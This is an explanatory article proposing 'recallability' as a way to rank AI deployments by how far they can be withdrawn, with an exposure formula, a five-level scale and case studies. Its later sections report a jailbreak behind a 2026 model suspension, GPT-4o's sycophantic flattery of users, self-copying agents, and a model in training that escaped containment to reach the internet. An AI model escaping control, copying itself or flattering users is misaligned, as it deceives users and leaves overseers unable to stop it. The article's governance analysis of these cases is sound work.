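# Recallability: ranking AI deployments by how far they can be withdrawn

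## What it means to withdraw an AI system after release

Recallability is the degree to which someone can withdraw an AI system after releasing it. Withdrawal means any act that ends a released system's availability or operation, and how much it achieves depends heavily on how the system was released. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Both were off by the next day, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) confirmed.

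If Anthropic had published the files that make up those models, no order could have had that effect. Nobody can recall such files after release, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with contributions from over 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls these releases "one-directional" because a developer can publish a closed model at any time, but nobody can withdraw it afterwards. Some of the framework's contributors work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own models this way, so the admission does not come from opponents of the practice.

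Most releases fall between these two cases. To place one, it helps to know what share of the running copies the person ordering the withdrawal can stop (the reach), how fast they can do it, and what remains afterwards (the residue). It also matters whether that person can withdraw the system from only some users, and how much the withdrawal costs.

### Who holds the copies

A model is a computer program that has learned from examples. It consists of many simple processing units with connections between them, and training adjusts the strength of each connection until the program does its task well. These strengths, called weights, are stored as numbers in a file, and anyone who copies the file has copied the model. A developer builds a system around the model. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that adds a chat window, web access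 and other parts. Filters that block dangerous requests are often part of the system rather than the model, so someone who copies the weights does not get those filters.

With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers that the developer or a partner runs. People use the model through an app or through an API, which lets other programs send it requests. They receive the model's answers but never its weights. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues note in *Beyond Release* (2025) that an API provider can identify its users, monitor them and block them at any time. If a cloud company also keeps the weights on its own machines, both it and the developer have to act to withdraw the model. This is one reason why O'Brien, Ee and Williams advise developers in *Deployment corrections* (2023) to be careful with partners who have access to weights.

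An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Each copy then belongs, in practice, to whoever has it, but not everyone who has a copy can run it. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that running Meta's large Llama 3.1 405B model locally took at least eight specialised chips, which would cost $200,000 or more, not counting servers. Many users of a model that size instead rent machines from a cloud provider, which can at least end the rental. Small models can't be cut off this way because they don't need rented machines. The same paper mentions a reduced version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that runs on a personal computer.

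An AI agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. A host can stop an agent that relies on a hosted model by cutting off its access, but not one that runs on downloaded weights. Self-propagating agents are the hardest to withdraw because they can copy themselves to new machines and keep working there, and there may be no list of the copies.

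Embedded systems are software inside a physical product, such as a car, a pacemaker or a robot. The owner has the copy, so the manufacturer may be able to change it remotely with an over-the-air update, or may have to ask the owner to bring the product in. Tartaro's *Recall and Withdrawal of AI systems*, which adapts an international guideline on consumer product recalls to AI, makes the same distinction: a company has to retrieve a physical product from every point of distribution, but it can deactivate, patch or roll back cloud software remotely (a rollback replaces the released version with an earlier one). For both, Tartaro asks for records that show every instance in use, where it is and who is responsible for it. A manufacturer with serial numbers and registered owners has something like these records, but the publisher of a downloadable file usually doesn't.

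Recallability is a property of a deployment, not of a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the powers of a host, including limiting use, revoking access, updating safeguards and discontinuing the model, and adds that a download ends each of them "with respect to that copy". A developer that serves a model from its own servers and also publishes the weights keeps full control over the copies it hosts but has none over the downloaded copies. Switching off the servers would mostly affect customers who had not downloaded the weights.

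### Four things that withdrawal can mean

When people say a company "pulled" a model, they may mean any of four acts. With a hosted model, the company can do two of them with one switch, which is probably why people so often confuse them.

The mildest way to withdraw a system is to stop new access, as when a company closes registration, deletes a download page or halts sales. Everyone who already has the system keeps it. When a hosting site such as Hugging Face takes down a set of weights, it only stops new downloads from that site. Bengio and colleagues judge that a takedown is still a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though determined ones can find a copy somebody has stored or uploaded elsewhere.

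A second act is to stop the copies that are already running. For a hosted model this means refusing requests or shutting down the servers. For a car it means an update or a visit to the workshop, and for downloaded weights it means persuading each holder to stop. Stopping can also be partial. O'Brien and colleagues describe several measures for hosted models: blocking particular users, capping how often anyone can use the model, removing a feature, forbidding a use, and shutting the model down entirely. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a company finds that agents built on its model are running a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company brings back an hourly limit on requests for everyone except approved customers in critical work, such as emergency services and energy firms. O'Brien and colleagues say that such restrictions are largely unenforceable once a model is open.

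Removing derived models is a third act, and it is much harder. Someone creates a derived model by altering a model's weights or training them further, and deleting the original does not remove it. Tse and colleagues point out that one person who strips the safeguards from an open model can pass the altered version to many others.

Hosted models can also leave derivatives behind through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. A developer can therefore shut down every server it owns while some of its model's abilities remain in a model it has never seen. To help trace such models, developers can build identifying marks into weights or behaviour, but nobody yet knows how to make these marks reliably survive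 later modification. Researchers are also working on ways to infer whether one model derives from another.

The last act is to undo effects that the system has already caused. The word "withdrawal" fits this poorly, because switching the system off doesn't undo them. If an agent has sent money, somebody must get it back, and if a model has written faulty code into a thousand programs, somebody must find and repair the code in each. Some effects, such as the leak of a secret, can't be undone. All of these effects belong to the residue however well the developer controls its own servers, so even a perfectly hosted model can have a large residue of this kind.

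### What EU law calls recall and withdrawal

The European Union's AI Act gives two of these acts legal names that differ from ordinary usage. Point 16 of the European Commission's *Article 3* text defines recall as any measure that aims to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use after it has already reached "deployers". A deployer is a person or body that uses the system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Recall is therefore the second act, stopping copies already in use. Point 17 defines withdrawal, which corresponds to the first act of stopping new access, as any measure that aims to keep a system still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Both definitions are unchanged in a version of *Article 3* that marks the 2026 amendments.

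In the Act, withdrawal is a weaker measure than recall and does not affect existing users. This is likely to confuse people who also read general discussions of AI, because in everyday speech withdrawing a product sounds at least as thorough as recalling it. Anthropic described what the US government had made it do as "recalling a commercial model", which fits the European definition of recall quite well, since the company disabled a service already in use.

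Neither definition covers derived models or effects already caused. Both apply to AI systems, and the Act defines general-purpose AI models separately in point 63, so a bare file of weights does not obviously fall under either definition. It is also unclear whether disabling a hobbyist's copy at home would count as recall, because a hobbyist is not a deployer.

The other difficulty is that both definitions depend on what a measure *aims* to do. A manufacturer that writes to 10,000 owners and hears back from 900 has carried out a recall in the full legal sense. This is reasonable in law, because the duty has to be defined before anyone can know how well the company performed it. But it helps little in comparing forms of release, where we need to know how many of the 10,000 copies stop being used.

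### Bombers and missiles

Nuclear strategists already treat the ability to recall a weapon as an advantage. *Pruning the Nuclear Triad* (Reif, Sharp and Bansak, 2011) sets out the traditional arguments for and against the three ways the United States can deliver nuclear weapons: bombers, land-based missiles and submarine-based missiles. The first argument for bombers is that a president can recall them after launch if new information arrives or the president decides against the attack, which is impossible with a missile in flight. Another is that a government can send bombers up as a visible warning without committing itself to an attack. US negotiators pressed for treaty rules that counted bombers' weapons more lightly than those on missiles, partly because bombers can be recalled and partly because they are slower and must get past air defences.

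However, Reif and colleagues note that bombers taking off might look like the start of an attack and so make a crisis worse. People can also be tempted to send something out more readily when they can call it back, and an AI developer confident in its off switch might likewise release systems more readily.

The comparison carries over to AI fairly well for the second act and poorly for the fourth. A published model resembles the missile and a hosted one the bomber, but a bomber crew can turn back only before it drops its bombs, while a hosted model starts to have effects with its first answer. The closest parallel is that recall is valuable because there is time to learn something between launch and impact. Being able to turn back is worth little if nobody is watching for trouble during that time.

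### A dimension beside likelihood and severity

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, as do Bengio and colleagues. Recallability is a proposed third dimension. It is not an established standard, and no regulator's definition quoted here includes it. The Act does mention irreversibility in its definition of a "serious incident", but there it describes the harm (an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure), not the system that caused it. Tse and colleagues assess an open release by its environment, the likely attackers, the capabilities it gives them and society's ability to cope. They argue that thresholds should be stricter for open models because so few controls remain after release. They treat the inability to withdraw a model as a reason for extra caution, but do not rate it separately.

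Recallability should be rated separately from severity because an assessor can easily rate how bad a failure is when it happens and leave open how long it will last. Duration is also the part of the harm that depends most on the form of release, which the developer chooses. In principle, severity includes duration, since a harm that lasts longer is more severe. If an assessor worked out the total damage from every possible failure, including the time it would take to stop each one, a separate rating would count the same thing twice.

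An illustration with invented numbers shows how large the difference can get. Suppose 10,000 businesses use a bookkeeping assistant, and the chance that it contains a serious hidden fault is 1 per cent. Once the fault is discovered, each business that still uses the faulty version loses €100 a day. If Nₜ is the number of businesses still using it on day t, the total loss over the following year is

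H = €100 × (N₁ + N₂ + … + N₃₆₅).

If the assistant is a hosted model that the developer switches off at the end of day 1, then N₁ is 10,000, every later term is zero, and the loss is €1 million. If it is instead software that the businesses have downloaded, news of the fault takes ten days to spread, after which 6,000 businesses stop using it and 4,000 continue for the rest of the year. The first ten days cost €10 million and the remaining 355 days cost €142 million, for a total of €152 million. With a 1 per cent chance of a fault, the expected loss is €10,000 for the hosted version and €1.52 million for the downloaded one. Both versions are equally likely to fail, and on any given day a failure costs an affected business the same under either version.

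The factor of 152 comes entirely from the invented inputs, mainly the assumption that the loss builds up day by day. If the fault instead emptied every business's bank account within the first hour, before anyone could react, the two versions would do the same damage, even though one of them can be switched off.

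## How to measure how far a deployment can be withdrawn

To measure how far a deployment can be withdrawn, an assessor must answer the five questions raised earlier about reach, speed, residue, selectivity and cost. Speed includes the time taken to notice a problem and decide to act, and selectivity covers cutting off a single function as well as a group of users.

### What counts as evidence

Measuring reach requires a count of the copies. For a hosted model, the count comes from the server records of the developer and any partner that holds the weights. For a product, it comes from the register of serial numbers and owners. Public weights usually come with a download count, but this is a poor substitute because one download can supply a thousand machines and another may never be used.

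Agents make counting harder because an agent can start other agents to do part of its work. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on AI agents, cites an earlier writer's observation that stopping an agent may require action on each of its sub-agents. A company that switches off the agent it started may therefore have stopped only one program out of twenty. The proposal also describes a way to limit agents that nobody can stop. Each agent carries a credential, and the businesses it deals with check the credential and refuse it if they know it to be revoked or out of date. The agent keeps running, but it can't complete a transaction with those businesses. An assessor can count this as reach only for transactions that go through such a check, and only after news of the revocation has reached the business running it.

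The speed of a withdrawal depends on how long detection, decision and stopping take, and each needs its own evidence. Past incidents show how long detection takes. A rehearsal shows how long a decision takes, especially if it is held while the person with the authority is asleep. A timed test shows how long stopping takes. *Beyond Training* (2026), which classifies controls on AI models in use, lists the documented procedures a hosted service needs for a full off-switch: limiting the rate of use, suspending one customer, retiring one version with notice, and closing the whole platform in a catastrophe. It credits four vendors with some of these procedures, but several of its examples concern planned retirement. Amazon's cloud service notifies customers and helps them move, and OpenAI announces retirements by email and on a public page. Such procedures are weak evidence of how a vendor would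 perform in an emergency, when there may be no time for notice.

Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June 2026 is better evidence, since deciding and stopping together took about a day at most. It isn't evidence about detection, because the government supplied the trigger. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports NVIDIA's statement that its Sentry hardware can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary. That figure covers only one kind of misbehaviour, which the hardware can recognise. An agent that stays inside its boundary could keep false accounts for months.

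To assess residue, the assessor needs an inventory of what survives a withdrawal. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a review of AI systems that change themselves, says a deletion claim should specify derived assets, older versions that are still accessible, and auxiliary information. Older versions matter because one attack described in the review compares a model's outputs from before and after a deletion, so a surviving old copy can help expose what the developer removed from the new one. The review also says that recovery from an attack on an agent has to address the model itself, credentials, pending actions, and corrupted skills that are still active.

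Effects in the outside world need their own entry in the inventory. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring agents, gives each type of action a default irreversibility score between 0 and 1. Reading a file scores 0, writing to a file with a saved history 0.1, sending an email 0.8, a committed payment 0.9 and a permanent deletion 1. Users should override these defaults where backups or approval steps make them inaccurate. Applying the scores to an agent's activity log gives a rough idea of how much a shutdown would leave behind.

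Selectivity is easy to test by cutting off one group and checking that everyone else still has service. Anthropic's shutdown had excellent reach but no selectivity, because an order about foreign nationals ended up cutting off every customer. An operator can separate only the groups it can tell apart, so an assessor should ask what the operator knows about its users as well as what its control panel can do.

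Evidence about how much disruption a withdrawal would cause comes from the people who would lose the service. *Silent Updates* (2026) offers a useful checklist for what providers disclose, including the minimum notice in days before a model retires, whether old and new versions overlap, and which version runs behind a chatbot. A customer who doesn't know which version it uses can't easily tell whether a withdrawal will affect it. Expected disruption also slows withdrawal, because an operator hesitates longer before a shutdown that will stop a hospital's work. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests narrowing what an agent may do where ending it would cause significant loss, with notice periods and remedies that the parties agree in advance.

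### Earlier ways of ranking hazards

Several fields already grade hazards by how far their damage can be undone. *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance* (Klinke and Renn, 2006) presents criteria that the German Advisory Council on Global Change chose with the help of expert surveys. Besides probability and extent of damage, they include ubiquity (how large an area the damage covers), persistency (how long it lasts), reversibility (whether the earlier situation can be restored, for example by replanting a forest) and delay (how long the damage takes to appear). One class of risk, named after Pandora's box, combines widespread, persistent and irreversible damage, which people often discover only after the cause has spread everywhere. Klinke and Renn recommend precaution for this class.

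Published weights resemble Pandora's box in how they spread, but these criteria all describe damage, not whether anyone can still stop its source. A factory that poisons a river scores badly on persistency even if its owner can close it within the hour. A published model that helps fraudsters may cause losses that banks can refund, even though nobody can withdraw the model. *Prometheus unbound*, an earlier report with much the same criteria, also lists "irreversibility" where the 2006 article lists "reversibility", so a high score would mean opposite things in the two.

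Nuclear waste specialists have a scale that comes closer to recallability. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Waste* (2011) treats retrievability as a matter of degree, with buried waste remaining retrievable in principle even in the distant future but taking more and more effort to recover. In its final report on the same project, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2011) divides the life of a waste package into six stages. At stage 1 the package is in a store, and workers can fetch it routinely. At stage 2 it is in an underground cell, and they can retrieve it by reversing the steps that put it there. At stage 3 the cell is sealed, so retrieval needs preparatory work underground. Workers would have to dig out the access tunnels again at stage 4 and make a new way down from the surface at stage 5. By stage 6 the packages are decaying, and eventually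 only mining will recover the waste. Britain's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management uses three levels in *Retrievability considerations for geological disposal*.

The agency's scale grades the effort of retrieval well, but it doesn't measure how far the waste has spread. It doesn't need to, because the waste stays in a limited space that its keepers chose, while copies of a program scatter. Each step on the scale that makes waste harder to retrieve also makes it safer, because the seals and backfill keep it away from people. Publishing a model's weights makes them harder to withdraw without adding any such barrier.

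In European law, the nearest equivalent is point (i) in the second paragraph of the EU AI Act's *Article 7*, which governs how the European Commission may add to the list of high-risk uses and applies to them from December 2027. The criterion is how far an AI system's outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means available. It concerns outcomes, such as a refused benefit, rather than the system that produced them. Under the same point, outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily reversible. A use qualifies for the list only if it poses a risk of that kind of harm, so the criterion can do little to distinguish between candidates. Point (g) covers dependence, but of people who can't opt out of an outcome, not of customers who would lose a service.

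*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) catalogues risks from general-purpose AI, including models that nobody can decommission because their weights are public. This entry covers leaked weights as well as released ones, so a hosted model can suddenly fall into the category. The entry does not distinguish degrees of spread, such as a leak to three people and a release to a million, and it gives no time scale. The catalogue also describes prioritizing risks by multiplying likelihood by severity, but this calculation does not include how long a system stays in use after someone tries to stop it.

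### A formula for exposure after the order

Reach and speed fit into one formula. Let r be the share of copies that the withdrawal will never reach, and suppose that the others stop at a steady proportional rate. The share still running t days after the order is then

S(t) = r + (1 − r) × exp(−t/T₁),

where T₁, the time constant, is a number of days that measures how slowly the reachable copies stop. After T₁ days about 37 per cent of them are still running, and after three times as long about 5 per cent. Adding up S(t) over a year gives the total exposure:

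E = 365r + (1 − r) × T₁ × (1 − exp(−365/T₁)).

Exposure is measured in equivalent days of full deployment. An exposure of 36.5 days could mean that every copy ran for 36.5 days after the order, or that a tenth of them ran for a full year. The table shows four examples with invented values of r and T₁.

| Deployment | r | T₁ (days) | Days from copies never reached | Days from copies that stop | Total of 365 |
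|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 0.01 | 0.1 | 3.65 | 0.1 | about 4 |
| Remotely updated product | 0.05 | 14 | 18.25 | 13.3 | about 32 |
| Product needing a workshop visit | 0.3 | 180 | 109.5 | 109.4 | about 219 |
| Public weights | 0.9 | 30 | 328.5 | 3.0 | about 332 |

With public weights, speed hardly matters. If every reachable copy stopped as soon as the order went out, the total would fall by only 3 days, slightly less than if one more copy in a hundred could be reached. In the workshop case, halving T₁ saves about 48 days and halving r saves about 31, so the manufacturer gains more from faster appointments than from tracing half of the missing owners.

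The formula counts time from the order to withdraw, so the time needed to detect a problem and decide on withdrawal must be added. If detection and decision take 30 days in total, while every copy keeps running, the figure for the hosted model rises from about 4 days to 34, a ninefold increase, and the figure for the public weights rises from 332 to 362. The operator of a hosted model with a good switch should therefore spend any additional money on detecting problems sooner.

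The formula assumes a steady rate, so a T₁ estimated from the first weeks will be too short if the most attentive owners respond first and the rest are slower. It also counts every copy equally, although one may serve a million people and another nobody. Weighting copies by use corrects this where usage figures exist. The formula leaves out any harm the system did before it stopped.

The formula fails for anything that spreads, because it treats the unreachable share as fixed. Suppose the 1 per cent of copies that survive in the hosted case can copy themselves, and their number doubles every week. In under seven weeks there are as many copies as before the order, but the formula still gives a total of 4 days for the year. For such systems, the assessor has to check whether copies multiply faster than people remove them. Public weights have a milder version of this problem, since people can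 keep sharing them after the official download page is gone.

### An ordered scale

Klinke and Renn asked whether busy agencies could handle so many criteria. They kept the whole list but also proposed sorting risks into three areas: normal, intermediate and intolerable. Five levels are enough for recallability. In the proposal below, as in the scale for nuclear waste, a higher number means withdrawal is harder.

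| Level | What withdrawal takes | Exposure in the year after the order | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator stops nearly all copies from its own controls | under 10 days | hosted model |
| 2 | The manufacturer sends a command, and most copies receive it | 10 to 60 days | remotely updated product |
| 3 | Somebody must deal with each copy, mostly from a list of known holders | 60 to 250 days | product needing a workshop visit |
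| 4 | Most copies belong to people whom nobody can identify or compel | over 250 days | public weights |
| 5 | Surviving copies can multiply | formula does not apply | self-propagating agent |

The cut-offs are judgements, and someone who assesses pacemakers might well set them elsewhere. The examples are typical cases, and a particular deployment may belong at a different level. For instance, a product with remote updates belongs at level 3 if most of its owners never connect it to the internet. A deployment's level can also change over time. Buried waste moves through its stages over decades or longer, but a hosted model can go from level 1 to level 4 on the day someone leaks its weights.

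Selectivity and disruption should be recorded beside the level, not averaged into it. Averaging could raise the score of a deployment that can't be withdrawn, just because withdrawing it would cause little disruption. An entry might read "level 1; all users at once; two clinics need 30 days' notice". It should also list any effects that would remain after a shutdown.

The score for a mixed deployment depends on the kind of harm being assessed, so an assessor should name the harm before choosing a level. Suppose a developer serves a model from its own machines and also publishes the weights, and the hosted copies account for 95 per cent of use. With the invented figures from the earlier table, the average exposure weighted by use is about 20 days, which is level 2. That score is fair for an ordinary fault that does harm in proportion to use. But a determined criminal needs only one downloaded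 copy, so the deployment belongs at level 4 if that is the concern.

### Scoring errors

A reasonable rule is to score an untested switch one level worse until someone has timed a drill. The most common temptation is probably to give it full marks, which ignores the chance that it fails. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the hosted model's switch doesn't work and that every copy runs on for the year. The expected exposure rises from about 4 days to about 40, which moves the deployment from level 1 to level 2.

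Nuclear regulators have also had to decide whether to require proof that something can be withdrawn. Countries that require waste to be retrievable before a repository closes require only that retrieval be possible in principle, without a demonstration. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's final report nevertheless advises designers to test the parts that retrieval depends on. Engineers have done some of this testing. The agency's November 2011 leaflet, *Compréhension internationale des notions de réversibilité des décisions et récupérabilité des déchets*, shows a Swedish trial in 2006 that removed rings of clay from around a package and a French trial in 2008 that pulled packages out of a model cell.

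Software needs such tests because recovery depends on small details. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which sorts AI agents' actions into five classes by how reversible they are, gives the example of a closed browser tab. In one configuration, the browser recovered text in a simple box but lost text in a more elaborate editor. Restoring an old version of a file can also erase a colleague's later work, so a drill should check whether the recovery itself caused damage. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* likewise recommends measuring whether harmless service resumes.

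Another error is to score only the official copy. A developer that deletes its own download page and reports complete success has measured only its control over one website. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, public repositories hold millions of models, and a substantial share of them are altered or combined versions of relatively few originals. People can make these versions without the developer's help or knowledge. The share r therefore has to include derived models that keep the ability in question, and an assessor who can't count them should give a range for r.

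The most serious mistake is to infer low severity from a good recallability score. Schemes for rating agents' actions keep the two separate. *AURA-Eval* (2026) scores the intensity, scale and reversibility of harm separately, and its reversibility score covers both whether the data can be restored and whether the real-world consequences can be undone. *Can You Undo It?* warns that an action can cause serious harm even if someone can make amends later. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models an agent's decisions mathematically. The operator in the model can review actions to catch harmful ones, undo harm afterwards, or remove the agent's ability to do the harm. When harm is irreversible, neither reviewing nor undoing can substitute for removing that ability.

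The nuclear agency similarly holds that being able to retrieve waste does not justify burying it before anyone has convincingly shown that the site is safe. A hosted agent that moves a bank's money can be far more dangerous at level 1 than a spelling checker with public weights at level 4.

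## Models served over the internet by their developer

Hosted models sit at level 1 of this scale because every request goes to machines that the developer or a partner controls. Unless somebody steals the weights, the running copies are almost fully recallable. It is much harder to recall what the model has already produced, abilities that competitors have copied from it, or models that customers refuse to give up.

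### From blocking an account to switching off a model

A request to a hosted model passes through several stages, and the developer can intervene at each one. A server identifies the account from a login or key and checks that it may use the service. Filters scan the request for dangerous content. A router then sends the request to a particular version of the model, and further filters may check the model's answer before the user sees it.

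The narrowest intervention is to block the account, so that its next request fails, but a banned user can open another. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a group of accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to its Claude models from countries where the company offers no service. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the operator was back within days, and within weeks was working from new subscriptions under new identities. Blocking a stolen key also cuts off its innocent owner. In another case from the same report, intruders used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

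A developer can also limit what the model does for a user without closing the account. Anthropic uses classifiers, small AI systems that watch for harmful requests and answers. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the service sends it to a less capable model, Opus 4.8 (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Users can still use Fable 5 for other requests. But a classifier catches only the kinds of request its makers thought of, and one strict enough to stop most attacks will also block harmless work.

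If an update introduced the fault, the developer can roll back to the earlier version, but only if the developer has kept that version and has enough machines ready to run it.

Switching the model off is the bluntest measure and requires the least knowledge, since anyone with the authority can do it without understanding what is wrong with the model. To build a filter, engineers need some idea of which requests are dangerous, and to roll back they need some idea of when the fault appeared.

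### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work.

At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. It required the company to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The directive gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards.

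On 30 June Anthropic gave a fuller account. It said the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) instead connects the order with a jailbreak published on X two days earlier. That article came out on 15 June, before Anthropic mentioned Amazon, and both events may have played a part.

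The government explained very little. The Commerce Department did not immediately answer the Associated Press on the evening of the order. The headline of *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026), written after the department lifted the controls, says the department "never explained" them. Nearly everything public about its reasons therefore comes from the company that opposed the controls.

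Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It expects every developer's safeguards to have such gaps, so the same standard would halt new releases across the industry. It also tested other models on the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. Several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could reproduce the one piece of exploit code. If those results are right, the shutdown left almost all of this ability available through other models. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted it to act through a transparent process set out in statute.

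The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a set of US organisations (more than a hundred companies and some government agencies, according to Zafar). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's own list of commitments includes giving government testers early access to new models and their safeguards. Fable returned on 1 July, though customers using it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait for a separate step.

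The shutdown was fast. *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (Associated Press via ABC News, 2026), stamped 10:29pm on 12 June, reports the company's statement that the models were offline. If that stamp is in Eastern time, Anthropic took about five hours at most, on a Friday evening. Even if every copy ran until the last minute, the exposure was about 0.2 days, far below the 10-day limit for level 1. Restoring Fable took 19 days. Anthropic had to satisfy the government before switching it back on, though it had been able to switch it off without agreeing that anything was wrong.

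Everyone lost access because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address gives at best a rough location, which doesn't establish nationality, since a French engineer may live in Ohio. Business customers make the problem harder because one company's API key can serve thousands of employees.

*Total Recall*, the consultancy Forrester's advice to business customers, points out that Anthropic could have kept Americans connected if it had held citizenship records and could show that its customers also restricted access by citizenship. Ensuring that partners who host or resell the model complied would have been harder still. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, likewise tells AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need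 controls on users' nationality. Citizenship records would make the next withdrawal more selective, but a developer would have to collect them from a vast number of people to prepare for an order that may never come.

Washington also asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A developer can leave people out far more easily before a release, when it starts from a short list of partners, than afterwards, when it has to sort through its existing users. This probably also explains why Mythos, whose users Anthropic already knew, came back before Fable.

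Forrester thinks few businesses suffered much from the withdrawal, because the models were so new that most had not yet built anything important on them. This is a consultancy's judgement, not a survey, but it is plausible for models released only three days earlier. Some inconvenience continued after the models returned, because Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often than before.

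That classifier suggests that a narrower measure could have met the government's concern, though it was not available on 12 June. A government that believed the danger was serious had good reason to want the model off in the meantime, and hosting makes this possible. Hosting also makes it easy for a government or a company to shut down a model on weak evidence, and if that evidence turns out to be wrong, every customer has lost the service needlessly.

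### GPT-4o: four days to roll back, six months to retire

An earlier episode at OpenAI provides evidence about detection, which the June case does not. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, in that it flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged them to act on impulse.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives OpenAI's timeline for withdrawing an update to the model behind ChatGPT. The company watched early use for two days and by Sunday 27 April was sure that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable during the change.

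So detection took about two days and the rollback about one. OpenAI could have noticed sooner, since some of its expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the automated tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good, and the company went ahead. Its response is a useful pattern for other operators, because changing the model's instructions partly fixed the problem within hours, before the rollback was complete.

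OpenAI found it much harder to retire GPT-4o altogether. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, some because they had arranged their work around how GPT-4o behaved and others because they had grown attached to its manner. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on had been a mistake, and promised plenty of notice next time.

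On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would again remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, this time on 13 February. The company said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on a given day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people, and some of them protested again.

This delay of about six months had no technical cause. OpenAI had switched GPT-4o off in August and could have left it off, but was no longer willing to. This was a planned retirement, and OpenAI might have kept the model off if it had been dangerous in some obvious way. However, people often disagree at first about whether a model is dangerous, as they did in June 2026. An operator is likely to wait if withdrawing a model is certain to anger its customers and it is unsure that doing so will prevent any harm.

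How long each model had been available probably explains much of the difference between these cases. Anthropic suspended Fable after three days and OpenAI rolled back its update after four, before many people could have come to depend on either. By August 2025, GPT-4o had been available for almost 15 months. The two quick withdrawals therefore may not predict what would happen if a developer withdrew a model that hospitals and banks had used for two years.

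Customers can reduce this pressure by preparing for a withdrawal. Forrester advises them to list every process that names a specific model, build software that can switch between providers, and test the replacement before they need it. The advice is meant to protect customers, but following it also makes it easier for a developer to go through with a withdrawal.

Some customers can't prepare for a model's withdrawal because they don't know which model they are using. Anthropic reports that over ten days, Moonshot AI secretly passed almost 300,000 requests to Claude from customers who believed they were using Kimi. If Anthropic had switched Claude off during that time, the customers' requests would have failed unless Moonshot sent them back to Kimi.

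### An alert without a stop

Even an operator that wants to stop a model may be slow to do it. On 20 September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training in a closed test environment gained unauthorised access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), which draws on the company's incident report, a monitoring system raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first successful question. A staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and roughly two and a half hours passed between the alert and the moment when staff shut the run down themselves. *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) gives the same sequence, with slightly different timings.

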